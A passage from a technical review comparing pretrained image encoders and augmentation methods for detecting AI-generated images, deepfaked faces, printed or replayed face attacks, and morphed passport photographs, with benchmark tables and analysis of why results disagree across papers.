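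Zhou and colleagues emphasize a set of 3,000 Midjourney pictures collected in late 2025, which the newer encoders matched most closely to the label "midjourney_images". They call this definitive evidence that the encoders were exposed to text from that platform. However, the same label was the second-closest match for the original CLIP, which was released in February 2021, before Midjourney existed. An encoder can therefore match the pictures to this label without exposure to Midjourney, although the newer encoders matched them much more strongly.

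The second test compares two versions of the largest DINOv3 encoder. Meta pretrained one on 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images. A probe on the web version detected 89.5% of Chameleon's fakes, while one on the satellite version detected only 12.1%. Both recognised more than 93% of the real photographs. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the web version's success. But the satellite dataset lacks both generated images and ordinary photographs of people, rooms and streets, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the encoder needed.

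Release dates provide a stricter control for individual generators. One of the diffusion models on which UnivFD improved appeared in December 2021, ten months after CLIP, so CLIP's pretraining data can't have contained its images. PixelDiT appeared in November 2025, after DINOv3, and the largest DINOv3 probe still scored 100.0% on it. An encoder can therefore support detection of a generator that was absent from both the encoder's pretraining data and the detector's training data. But DINOv3 may have benefited from pretraining on images made by related diffusion models. Measuring that benefit would require comparing two encoders with the same architecture and the same photographs, one pretrained with generated images and one without.

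### Traces that generators share

Transfer is also possible if different generators leave similar traces. Cozzolino and colleagues looked for such traces by making generated copies of real photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a photograph into a smaller array of numbers.
2. The diffusion process runs in reverse for part of its length, which adds noise in a predictable way.
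3. The process runs forward again and removes the noise.
4. The autoencoder turns the result back into a picture.

Researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 to make copies of 1,000 photographs at many noise levels. With only a little added noise, a copy shows the same scene as the original, down to small details. As the noise increased, the detector's average score passed the threshold for "generated" well before the copies differed noticeably from the originals, so visible mistakes such as a sixth finger can't be the only cue. The detector usually still classifies a copy as real if it has only passed through the autoencoder, so the decisive trace must come from the diffusion steps.

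The team then located the trace by combining the low frequencies (broad structure) of each photograph with the high frequencies (fine detail) of its copy, and vice versa. The detector tended to classify a mixture as generated when the low frequencies came from the copy, and as real when they came from the photograph. Restoring only the lowest frequencies, up to 0.05 on the paper's scale, was enough to change its decision. This could explain why moderate compression and resizing do little harm, since both mainly affect fine detail. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also attributes DINOv3's transfer to broad, low-frequency structure.

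Cozzolino and colleagues propose that generated images vary less than photographs. They measured this in the autoencoder's compressed representation with the *effective dimensionality*,

$$\mathrm{ED}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the total variance along direction $j$. If two directions each hold half of the variance, the result is 2. If one holds 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. The value fell as the copies went through more of the diffusion process, with a partial recovery near the end.

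These controls remove differences in content, camera and source between the real and generated images. But both generators in the experiment are versions of Stable Diffusion, and the detector had trained on one of them, so the experiment doesn't show that all generators leave the same trace. It also isn't evidence against the exposure hypothesis. An encoder may represent low-frequency traces well because its pretraining data contained many diffusion images.

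Other work suggests that real photographs vary less than generated images. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that frozen CLIP features put real photographs in a compact cluster, with most generated images scattered outside it. A detector could then recognise a new generator's images simply because they fall outside the cluster. This doesn't contradict Cozzolino and colleagues, who found less variety in generated images, because they measured the autoencoder's representation rather than CLIP's features. The evidence for the CLIP cluster is weaker, however, since it rests on a two-dimensional plot of GenImage, where real and generated images have different sources.

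### Does training fewer weights help?

A third explanation for transfer is that a small classifier has little capacity to memorise features specific to the generator it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding LoRA to three encoders and retraining on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows accuracy on Chameleon in per cent.

| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
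| MetaCLIP 2 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 95.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 |
| DINOv3 | 91.4 | 80.3 | 71.8 |

LoRA lowered every result, which they attribute to overfitting to traces of the training generator. But MetaCLIP 2 did better at rank 8 than at rank 4, so training more weights didn't always make results worse. In the study by Cozzolino and colleagues, however, LoRA raised DINOv3's average on unseen generators from 98.6% to 99.4%.

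Differences in training data or metrics might explain the conflict, though neither paper tests these possibilities. If the real and generated training images differ in file format, a network with more freedom to adapt can learn to use that difference as a shortcut. Cozzolino and colleagues had removed such differences from their training data. Their test used AUROC, while Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

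Detectors did much worse on face forgeries when the whole encoder was frozen. Yermakov and colleagues trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and report the following mean AUROC, in per cent, over 14 other datasets.

| Encoder | Linear probe | With normalisation tuning | With GenD's extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 70.7 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| DINOv3 | 74.9 | 91.3 | 91.6 |

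Tuning the normalisation layers added 14 to 20 points, while the extra losses and scaling added less than one. The frozen features evidently contained useful information that a linear classifier couldn't extract, though much of what training made usable may be sensitivity to blending.

The choice among the light methods mattered much less than avoiding full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison with CLIP on 13 datasets, LoRA averaged 91.9% and normalisation tuning 90.8%. With GenD's other components, LoRA averaged 91.4% and normalisation tuning 92.1%. Full fine-tuning averaged 57.9%. These scores may be slightly optimistic, because the team used videos from four of the test datasets to monitor training, though not the test videos themselves.

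Full fine-tuning can outperform a linear probe on average. *CLIPping the Deception* (2024) tested CLIP on 18 sets of generated or manipulated images, and full fine-tuning averaged 88.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the probe. Fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe on images from the diffusion model SDXL (97.4% versus 83.9%) but less accurate on those from GauGAN (65.7% versus 88.1%). A developer who can't predict the next generator may prefer the probe for its steadier results.

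### Transmission and recapture

Newer encoders tolerate moderate compression, but generated images are harder to detect after they have passed through a messaging app or a second camera. Zhou and colleagues tested both cases on RRDataset. The table gives the percentage of generated images that each detector caught.

| Detector | Original file | Photographed or scanned copy | Sent through social media |
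|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 probe | 93.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| DINOv3 probe | 93.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Perception Encoder probe | 94.9 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
| DDA | 89.5 | 29.8 | 53.2 |
| NPR | 74.9 | 8.3 | 0.2 |

NPR, which relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, failed almost completely. The probes lost less of their ability to detect fakes, but even the best missed over a quarter of them after either treatment.

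Nearly all of DINOv3's errors were missed fakes, since it recognised at least 95% of the real photographs in every condition. SigLIP 2 wrongly flagged 51% of the real photographs that had passed through social media. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image as fake might help DINOv3, but it would make SigLIP 2 flag even more real photographs.

Strong blur had a similar effect. The Perception Encoder's accuracy fell to 77.8% at the highest blur level Zhou and colleagues tried, and Cozzolino and colleagues found that heavy blur or noise made DINOv3 miss more fakes. Neither group trained on degraded images, so the results don't show how much accuracy nuisance augmentation would recover.

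### Photographs rebuilt by an autoencoder

Passing a real photograph through a diffusion model's autoencoder may slightly change every pixel, but the scene stays the same. Zhou and colleagues' DINOv3 probe flagged 0.4% to 7.9% of these rebuilt photographs as fake, depending on the autoencoder, and the Perception Encoder probe flagged 2.4% to 17.0%. DDA, which was trained on reconstructions, flagged 68.2% to 99.7%.

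Zhou and colleagues count the low rates as a serious failure, but Cozzolino and colleagues, who observed nearly the same behaviour, present it as a strength. In their test, passing photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the share that DINOv3 classified as real only from 97.9% to 95.5%.

The two papers disagree about how to label a real photograph rebuilt by an autoencoder, not about the detector. If an operator wants to know whether the scene is real, the photograph is genuine and flagging it is a false alarm, but it counts as an attack if the operator wants to know whether any generator component has processed the file. An attacker can't use a detector's tolerance of autoencoders to disguise a fully generated image, but could use it to hide other processing.

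Developers can train detectors for the stricter definition. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, for example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do so with a LoRA-tuned DINOv3 and two kinds of reconstruction.

### Edits to part of an image

Most linear probes use a single vector for the whole picture, which can hide a small edit. Suppose, in a simplified example, that this vector is the average of the features from all patches of the image. Each untouched patch contributes −1 to the score and each generated patch +3. A fully generated image scores 3. If a generator has redrawn 10% of a photograph, the score is

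$$0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times3=-0.6,$$

and the detector calls it real. The edit would have to cover more than a quarter of the picture to be noticed.

The four newer probes of Zhou and colleagues caught between 45% and 62% of the edits in BR-Gen, a dataset of photographs with regions redrawn by diffusion models. Effort, a detector that adapts more of CLIP, caught 77% to 80%. This comparison favours detectors that label many images fake, because it counts only edited images. On Chameleon, Effort flagged 61% of the real photographs, while three of the four probes flagged less than 7%. Some of Effort's advantage may therefore come from a lower threshold for calling an image fake.

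Abdullah and colleagues addressed the averaging problem with tunable attention pooling (TAP), which keeps the encoder frozen but learns how much weight to give each patch. In the example above, if TAP gave the edited patches half of the total weight, the score would rise from −0.6 to 1. On OpenSDI, TAP raised the accuracy of one Perception Encoder from 86.2% to 91.7% and of the other from 89.8% to 93.0%. The labelled training data included edited images, so the detector could learn the weighting from examples.

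But on GenImage, which contains only fully generated images, TAP lowered the smaller encoder's average from 89.6% to 86.4% and the larger one's from 97.2% to 95.7%. The larger encoder's score fell most on Midjourney, and the smaller one's on BigGAN. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the patch features let the classifier overfit to traces of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Whole-face synthesis and face editing on DF40

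Delibaşoğlu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection*, compared the two kinds of forgery on faces. He trained linear probes on the features of three encoders, using about 21,000 real and 20,000 fake faces. Most of the fakes came from GANs, and the rest were face swaps. The encoders were an ImageNet classifier (ViT), DINOv3 and C-RADIOv4, which NVIDIA trained to reproduce the features of several other models.

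He tested the probes on four subsets of DF40. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) uses the same subsets and lists Midjourney and WhichFaceIsReal under entire face synthesis, and CollabDiff and StyleCLIP under face editing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the share of fakes caught in brackets.

| Probe | Midjourney | WhichFaceIsReal | CollabDiff | StyleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 99.1 (100.0) | 77.1 (57.8) | 50.8 (99.9) | 43.6 (99.8) |
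| DINOv3 | 88.8 (99.5) | 90.6 (82.5) | 53.2 (99.9) | 31.9 (99.4) |
| C-RADIOv4 | 93.5 (97.1) | 72.1 (48.2) | 57.7 (94.2) | 64.0 (94.3) |

Accuracy is much lower on the two editing subsets, CollabDiff and StyleCLIP, because the probes flagged the real faces as fake. The published precision and recall imply that DINOv3 did this for about 94% of the real faces in CollabDiff and 92% of those in StyleCLIP. Delibaşoğlu concludes that frozen features struggle with local edits, but the probes caught nearly all the edited faces.

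The real images in those two subsets are only about 90 by 120 pixels, and the program had to enlarge them before testing. Delibaşoğlu names this as a main cause of the failure. The change from whole-face synthesis to editing coincides with a change in the quality of the real images, so the experiment can't separate their effects. StyleCLIP is also a doubtful example of a local edit, since it changes a face by regenerating the whole picture with StyleGAN.

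The whole-face results also need some caution. The fakes in WhichFaceIsReal were made with StyleGAN, as were the 9,000 training fakes from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, so the WhichFaceIsReal subset tests new images from a familiar family of generators. Midjourney is a better example of an unseen attack, and all three probes caught at least 97% of its faces.

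## Face presentation attacks: simulated print and screen artefacts against pretrained encoders

A printed or replayed face often comes from a genuine picture of the victim, so it has no blending seam or generator traces. The detector therefore has to find signs that the camera filmed paper or a screen instead of skin. A developer can simulate those signs on real photographs to create training data, or rely on a pretrained encoder whose features may already respond to them.

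### What a print or a screen does to a face

A genuine sample passes through a camera once. An attack sample passes through a camera, then a printer or display, then a second camera.

Printers mix a few inks, usually cyan, magenta, yellow and black. They can't reproduce every colour that a camera records, so skin tones shift. They create intermediate shades by *halftoning*, which prints tiny dots of varying size or spacing that a sharp enough camera picks up.

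A screen and a camera's sensor are both grids of pixels, and two grids that don't quite match produce broad bands called *moiré patterns*. If 100 columns of screen pixels fall on 104 columns of the sensor, the grids drift out of step and back four times across the picture, leaving four bands that were not in the original photograph. The screen's glass may also reflect the room or the person holding the camera.

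### How FAS-Aug simulates the second recording

Cai, Soh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing*, turned these effects into eight image operations, which they call FAS-Aug.

| Operation | What the program does | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Colour diversity | Converts the image from one colour profile to another | Unchanged |
| Low resolution | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again | Unchanged |
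| Hand trembling | Blurs the image in one direction | Unchanged |
| Printer colours | Converts the image to four inks and back | Attack |
| Clustered-dot halftone | Mixes in a copy of the image built from 3 × 3 dot patterns | Attack |
| Blue-noise halftone | Mixes in a fine random texture | Attack |
| Reflection | Mixes in one of 90 background pictures | Attack |
| Moiré pattern | Mixes in one of 190 screen textures | Attack |

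The operations that keep the label are nuisance augmentation, since a shaky hand can blur a real face as easily as a print. The others are attack simulation. Halftones, reflections and moiré patterns all use the same formula, which mixes the face image $I$ with a pattern $B$:

$$\hat I=(1-\gamma)\,I+\gamma B.$$

For moiré patterns, the program draws $\gamma$ between 0.01 and 0.3. At 0.1, a skin pixel with a brightness of 150 becomes $0.9\times150+0.1\times255\approx160$ under a white part of the texture and 135 under a black part, so smooth skin gets stripes that differ in brightness by about 25 levels. At 0.01, the difference is less than 3 levels. To make the textures, the program tiles one of 19 layouts of screen elements and warps the result, as if the camera were viewing the screen from an angle.

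The printer-colour operation changes an image's colours by deliberately mismatching two conversions. It calculates the amount of each ink with a simple standard formula, then converts the inks back to screen colours with a real printing profile, which doesn't exactly reverse the formula.

### What FAS-Aug gained

Cai and colleagues compared FAS-Aug with general augmentation, such as rotation, contrast changes and blanking out part of the image. Their leave-one-dataset-out tests on the four standard datasets (MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU) mainly measure performance under new recording conditions. The table gives the mean of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates, in per cent, averaged over the four tests.

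| Network | General augmentation | FAS-Aug | FAS-Aug with two extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| ViT-Adapter | 17.2 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| ViT-Convpass | 11.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 |

Switching from general augmentation to FAS-Aug lowered the error by 2.0 to 2.6 points. ViT-Adapter and ViT-Convpass are the same vision transformer with different small trainable modules, yet their errors differ by about six points under either augmentation, so how a developer adapts an encoder can matter more than which of these augmentations they choose. Developers can also combine the two augmentations. On OULU-NPU, ViT-Convpass had an error of 10.7% with general augmentation, 8.3% with FAS-Aug and 6.7% with both.

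FAS-Aug doesn't always help. With CASIA-FASD as the test dataset, it raised ResNet-18's error from 18.0% to 21.5%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the network had come to rely on the simulated artefacts. A moiré pattern suggests a screen, but a face without one may still be fake, because printed photographs rarely have one.

One of their extra losses addresses this by penalising uneven performance:

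$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m),$$

where $R_i$ is the average loss on attacks from source $i$. Each dataset counts as one source and its altered copies as another, so a network pays a penalty if it masters one set of attacks and neglects the rest. The other extra loss pulls the features of real faces together. With both, ResNet-18's error on CASIA-FASD fell to 19.5%, still higher than with general augmentation.

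Simulation also helped FLIP-MCL, a detector that fine-tunes CLIP's large pretrained image and text encoders. FAS-Aug reduced its error on OULU-NPU from 8.7% to 7.4%.

In the closest test of unseen attacks, Cai and colleagues trained ViT-Convpass on only real faces and one type of simulated artefact at a time, and tested it on OULU-NPU. It did about as well as, or better than, two older detectors trained on actual attacks, but those detectors had AUROCs of only 63% and 80%.

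A three-dimensional mask has no halftone dots or pixel grid. When Cai and colleagues trained on one mask dataset and tested on another, FAS-Aug lowered the error from 43.7% to 42.6% in one pairing and from 4.3% to 3.9% in the other. They credit these small gains to the simulated differences between cameras.

### Training on one dataset at a time

Two benchmarks from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, test pretrained encoders under harder conditions. Each detector is trained on only one of the four datasets and tested on all four, which gives four results within a dataset and twelve across datasets. The linear-probe benchmark by Lorenz and colleagues uses 24 frozen encoders. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, by Lorenz, George and Marcel, fine-tunes 32 encoders with LoRA.

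The LoRA paper also tested nine vision-language models without any training. Each model rated the authenticity of a face from 0 to 1 in response to a fixed prompt. Their average errors ranged from 35% to 50%, where 50% is chance. InternVL3-14B did much better on CASIA-FASD, with an error of 14.4%, but reached 48.8% on Replay-Attack. The test used compressed model weights and only one prompt, so better prompts might improve the results. *FoundPAD* (Ozgur, Caldeira and colleagues, 2025) tried a simpler version that also failed, in which CLIP matched each face to either "biometric presentation attack" or "bona-fide presentation", with errors from 41% to 58%.

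Training helped a great deal within each dataset. With LoRA, each of the 32 encoders had an average ACER between 0.3% and 5.2% within datasets, but between 19.8% and 42.6% across datasets. The table compares both methods on six encoders.

| Encoder | Probe, within | Probe, across | LoRA, within | LoRA, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.6 | 31.6 | 0.3 | 21.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 10.6 | 34.0 | 0.4 | 23.7 |
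| DINOv2 giant | 8.4 | 39.7 | 1.8 | 38.4 |
| DINOv2 giant with registers | 8.6 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 20.4 |
| BEiT-large | 9.1 | 36.0 | 1.9 | 39.7 |
| InternViT-6B | 1.6 | 32.0 | 0.7 | 39.8 |

*Registers* are extra inputs that a transformer can use to store information about the whole image without overwriting the features of background patches.

LoRA reduced every within-dataset error, but its effect across datasets varied, from improving results by 19 points for DINOv2 with registers to worsening them by eight for InternViT-6B. A developer choosing an encoder by within-dataset results could easily pick InternViT-6B, which had one of the highest errors on other datasets.

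Lorenz and colleagues compared these encoders with detectors designed for presentation attacks. DeepPixBiS, a compact convolutional network that classifies each region of the face separately, had an error of 3.4% within datasets and 43.1% across them. FLIP-MCL, which is built on CLIP, had a cross-dataset error of 22.9%. A CLIP encoder of about the same size, adapted with LoRA and without any text, reached 22.3%. FLIP-MCL's advantage over DeepPixBiS therefore probably comes more from CLIP's pretraining than from the specialist design, although the two detectors differ in many other ways.

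### Features that group by dataset

To investigate the losses, Lorenz and colleagues plotted the features of the three best LoRA encoders in two dimensions. The points grouped mainly by source dataset and less by whether the face was real. LoRA had separated real and attack samples better within each dataset but had not produced one boundary that worked for all of them, so a threshold set on one dataset can be wrong for another.

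A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The benchmark reports errors only at the threshold carried over from the training dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a new threshold would recover.

Error depended heavily on the training dataset. CLIP ViT-B/32 with LoRA averaged about 10% error on the other datasets after training on Replay-Attack, but about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD. But no dataset was the best source for every detector. The next table gives the average error (%) on the three other datasets, calculated from the published results for each pair of training and test datasets.

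| Detector | Trained on MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, probe (Lorenz and colleagues) | 39.4 | 26.9 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
| InternViT-6B, probe (Lorenz and colleagues) | 25.5 | 25.1 | 34.7 | 42.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LoRA (Ozgur and colleagues) | 18.8 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 13.4 |

OULU-NPU has the most training images of the four and was filmed with six phones. It was the best source for the detector by Ozgur and colleagues and the worst for InternViT-6B, so a larger and more varied dataset doesn't guarantee better transfer.

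### Pretraining data and model size

Web-scale pretraining seems to help up to a point. Eight of the 32 encoders were pretrained only on ImageNet, on at most 14 million images, and the best of them had an error of 37.0% across datasets after LoRA fine-tuning. The ten encoders with the lowest errors were all pretrained on at least 142 million images. Above that size, more data didn't reliably help. SigLIP, pretrained on about 10 billion images, had errors of 33% to 34%, while the original CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million, had errors below 24%.

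Unlike the ImageNet encoders, CLIP was also trained to match pictures with captions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the type of training.

Model size was an even poorer guide to performance. CLIP ViT-B/32, with about 90 million weights, beat EVA-CLIP, which has eight billion weights and had an error of 26.7%. With linear probes, the larger InternViT had a much lower error than the smaller one (32.0% against 47.7%), but after LoRA the gap was less than three percentage points. In the CLIP family, the smallest encoders transferred slightly better than the larger ones under both methods.

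### Training on several datasets

Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pretrained encoders. They compared 15 models by training on three of the same four datasets and testing on the fourth. For their final detector, they fine-tuned all of the base-size DINOv2 with registers and added FAS-Aug and two patch methods. One pastes pieces of real faces into attack images, and the other trains the detector to classify each patch as well as the whole image.

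They compared the encoders without these additions, which separates the encoder's contribution from that of the rest of the recipe. The table gives AUROC in per cent for each test dataset.

| Detector | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | 91.8 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| CLIP | 98.5 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 97.5 | 98.3 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
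| The same, with FAS-Aug and patch methods | 97.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 97.7 |

Replacing the standard transformer with DINOv2 raised the mean by 2.3 points, and the three additions raised it by another 1.4. Nearly all of the 1.4-point gain came from Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. Feng and colleagues did not add FAS-Aug alone, so its share of that gain is unknown.

Their results also don't show that a newer encoder is always necessary. With FAS-Aug and the two extra losses, Cai and colleagues' older vision transformer averaged 97.8% on the same four tests. When both teams trained on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, the newer detector did clearly better, with an error of 8.3% versus 16.9% on CASIA-FASD and 12.1% versus 15.1% on OULU-NPU. Better pretraining may matter more when the labelled data is less varied, though the two recipes differ in more than the encoder.

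Published comparisons can also hide differences in training data. Feng and colleagues list FLIP with an error of 2.3% on OULU-NPU, but Cai and colleagues got 8.7% when they ran FLIP-MCL without CelebA-Spoof as additional training data. The extra data may explain much of that gap.

### Why the two groups disagree

Both groups tested the base-size DINOv2 with registers. Lorenz and colleagues measured a cross-dataset error of 36.1% after fine-tuning it with LoRA, while Feng and colleagues' full recipe had an average error of 7.6%. That recipe used three training datasets instead of one, updated every weight in the encoder and added simulated attacks, so the encoder alone can't account for either result.

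In FoundPAD, Ozgur and colleagues applied LoRA to CLIP in the same way throughout and varied the number of training datasets. Going from one dataset to three cut the average error from 16.8% to 10.6% for the base model and from 15.5% to 9.7% for the large one. The extra datasets may help because a cue that works in all three is less likely to depend on a particular camera or room. The remaining difference between the two groups probably comes from fine-tuning, augmentation and how they measured errors.

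Lorenz and colleagues attribute part of the loss in their linear-probe benchmark to training on one dataset, and they expect adaptation to reduce it. They show that light adaptation to one dataset isn't enough, which is compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that a pretrained encoder can do well after more varied training.

The two groups' results on registers are harder to reconcile. Feng and colleagues credit registers with making DINOv2 more reliable, but the version with registers beat ordinary DINOv2 by only 0.7 points of AUROC. In the LoRA benchmark, registers nearly halved the giant model's cross-dataset error but raised the base model's error from 32.3% to 36.1%.

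Adding datasets can also increase error if they contain only one class. Cai and colleagues added real faces from two further datasets to the training data for ViT-Convpass with FAS-Aug. Its error on MSU-MFSD rose from 5.3% to 20.0%, and the two extra losses brought it down to 6.9%. They blame the rise on the imbalance between real and attack samples. The model may also have learned to use the source dataset as a shortcut, since every image from the added datasets was real.

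Ozgur and colleagues' results raise a further doubt about pretraining. They trained the same transformers from random weights, and the base model had an average error of 10.4% with three training datasets, about the same as pretrained CLIP with LoRA. The large model's error was 23.0%, compared with 9.7% for the pretrained version. The base result is surprising because transformers normally need far more data than these datasets contain. If it holds up, pretraining helped mainly by making a larger network trainable on little data.

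### New attack types or new recordings?

Several studies suggest that a new attack type harms detection less than a change of dataset. *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2025) used SiW, a dataset of prints and replays, and held out one attack type at a time. Its detector averaged 0.6% error, against 0.8% for the best earlier method. But the training included FAS-Aug, which simulates both prints and screens, so the detector was trained on a simulated version of even the held-out attack. The paper did not repeat the test without FAS-Aug.

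Gonzalez-Soler, Tapia and Busch (2025), in *Are Foundation Models All You Need for Zero-shot Face Presentation Attack Detection?*, tested a wider range of attacks. Despite the title, they kept the encoder frozen but trained a classifier on labelled attacks. On SiW-Mv2, which has 14 attack types, they trained on 13 and tested on the remaining one. CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 3.9% error, against 9.4% for the dataset's baseline. When they trained the classifier for the same encoder on three of the four standard datasets and tested it on the fourth, the average error was 21.5%.

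The error on SiW-Mv2 varied widely between attacks. It was at most 1.3% on every kind of mask, but 13.0% on replays, 12.8% on makeup that hides the wearer's identity and 9.5% on prints. When silicone masks were left out of training, several other kinds of mask remained, which may have made the silicone masks easier to detect. At a threshold strict enough to miss only 1% of replays, the detector rejected 41% of real faces.

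Results on the standard datasets also suggest that recording conditions matter more than unfamiliar attacks. MSU-MFSD contains ordinary prints and replays, as do the other three datasets, while CASIA-FASD also has warped photographs and photographs with parts cut out. If unfamiliar attacks were the main problem, CASIA-FASD should be harder, but Ozgur and colleagues' base CLIP model had an error of 4.9% there and 21.0% on MSU-MFSD. The 2026 detector by Feng and colleagues also had a lower error on CASIA-FASD (4.5%) than on MSU-MFSD (8.9%). Cai and colleagues' best detector had a higher error on CASIA-FASD (7.3%) than on MSU-MFSD (4.6%), so the pattern depends partly on the detector.

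OULU-NPU allows a closer comparison because its standard tests change one condition at a time. Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues obtained the following errors on OULU-NPU by averaging the scores of a CLIP detector and a DINO detector.

| Difference between training and test data | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Lighting and background | 4.65 |
| Printers and screens | 3.24 |
| Phone camera | 2.06 |
| All of these together | 5.14 |
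| Training on the three other datasets instead | 15.34 |

In the OULU-NPU tests, a new phone caused the smallest error, and changing the phone, the surroundings and the attack equipment together led to only a third of the error that came with training on other datasets. The OULU-NPU videos all come from one collection, made with six similar devices. The other datasets date from 2012 to 2015 and differ in their participants, image quality and methods of making attacks. Most of the loss appears only when all these conditions change along with the camera, so "new camera" is too narrow a name for the problem.

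## Morphed passport photographs: self-made morphs against pretrained features

A morph is one portrait that face recognition software matches to two people. Several European countries still let passport applicants supply their own photograph, as Colbois and Marcel note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Attack-Agnostic Features for Morphing Attack Detection* (2024). One person can apply with a morph and share the passport with the other. Printing and scanning the morph may remove the traces that a detector needs, whereas when someone holds a printed face up to a camera, the print itself leaves traces that a detector can find.

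The detectors below use only the passport photograph, which is all an office has when it checks a document without its holder present. A border gate could also compare the photograph with a live picture of the traveller.

### Two ways to make a morph

The older way to morph faces is *landmark morphing*. A program marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, warps the pictures until the points coincide, and averages the pixels. The faces never fit perfectly between the marked points. Suppose a dark iris (brightness 40) meets the white of the eye (200), and the edge lies two pixels further right in one picture than in the other. The average then contains a strip two pixels wide at brightness 120, which looks like a faint second outline, or "ghost". Attackers often smooth or retouch these ghosts.

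The newer morphing method converts each face into a vector, computes a vector between the two, and uses a generator to turn that vector into a new face. This leaves no misaligned pixels, but other traces remain. According to *SelfMAD* (Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues, 2025), GANs tend to leave regular geometric patterns, while diffusion models leave an unusual distribution of energy across frequencies.

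### Morphing a person with themselves

In *Towards Generalizable Morph Attack Detection with Consistency Regularization*, Kashiani, Alipour Talemi and colleagues (2023) made extra training morphs from two photographs of the same person. They randomly altered one photograph, for example with noise, blur or compression, and passed both to a real morphing tool (StyleGAN, OpenCV or FaceMorpher). The two faces fit well, so the morph had few visible ghosts and the network had to learn subtler traces. As nuisance augmentation, they also gave training images the colours and textures of other photographs.

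They combined this with *consistency regularisation*, which penalises the network if its response changes between versions of a morph. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}.$$

The prediction term measures how much the output probabilities for a morph differ from those for a self-morph, a restyled copy or a morph from another tool. The features term does the same for the network's internal features at several depths.

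In one experiment, the labelled morphs came from FaceMorpher and the test morphs from three other tools. At a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine photographs, an ordinary network missed 17% of the morphs from MIPGAN, 45% from StyleGAN2 and 61% from OpenCV. The full method missed none. (The paper also gives it an EER of 4.28% on MIPGAN, which contradicts that result.)

These attacks were probably not all unseen. StyleGAN and OpenCV are among the tools used to make the self-morphs, and MIPGAN is built on StyleGAN. Much of the method's success may therefore come from better use of familiar tools.

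### SelfMAD's simulated traces

Ivanovska and colleagues removed the morphing tools from training altogether. SelfMAD starts from 25,000 "genuine" faces in SMDD, a dataset of synthetic portraits that avoids the privacy problems of real ones. It makes pseudo-fakes in three steps:

1. The program changes a face's colours, brightness and contrast, and either sharpens it or lowers its resolution. This copy keeps the label "genuine".
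2. It shifts, stretches and bends the copy, then blends it with the original, either everywhere or only in some parts of the face. A blended pixel is $aI'+(1-a)I$, where $I'$ is the distorted copy, $I$ the original, and $a$ a random choice from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. The result counts as an attack.
3. To imitate a generator, it draws a random grid, checkerboard or set of lines and mixes the strengths of the pattern's frequencies into those of the blended picture:

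$$|F'|=(1-k)\,|F_{\text{picture}}|+k\,|F_{\text{pattern}}|.$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the pattern. The program keeps the picture's phase, which determines where the edges lie, so the face remains recognisable. This version is also an attack.

Half of SelfMAD's blends give both versions of the face equal weight, as in an even morph of two people, whereas half of self-blended images replace the face completely. On 14 sets of morphs, SelfMAD had an average EER of 5.6%, compared with 27.6% for a detector trained on self-blended images. The two detectors were also trained on different faces, so the blending may not explain the whole gap.

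An ablation tested whether the frequency patterns helped. The next table gives the EER in per cent, and its first row is an average calculated from the published results.

| Test morphs | Blending only | Blending and frequency patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark, mean of eight sets | 3.70 | 2.12 |
| StyleGAN2, FRGC portraits | 8.02 | 15.84 |
| StyleGAN2, FERET portraits | 21.05 | 18.14 |
| StyleGAN2, FRLL portraits | 9.36 | 10.34 |
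| MorCode (GAN) | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Morph-PIPE (diffusion) | 2.21 | 5.89 |
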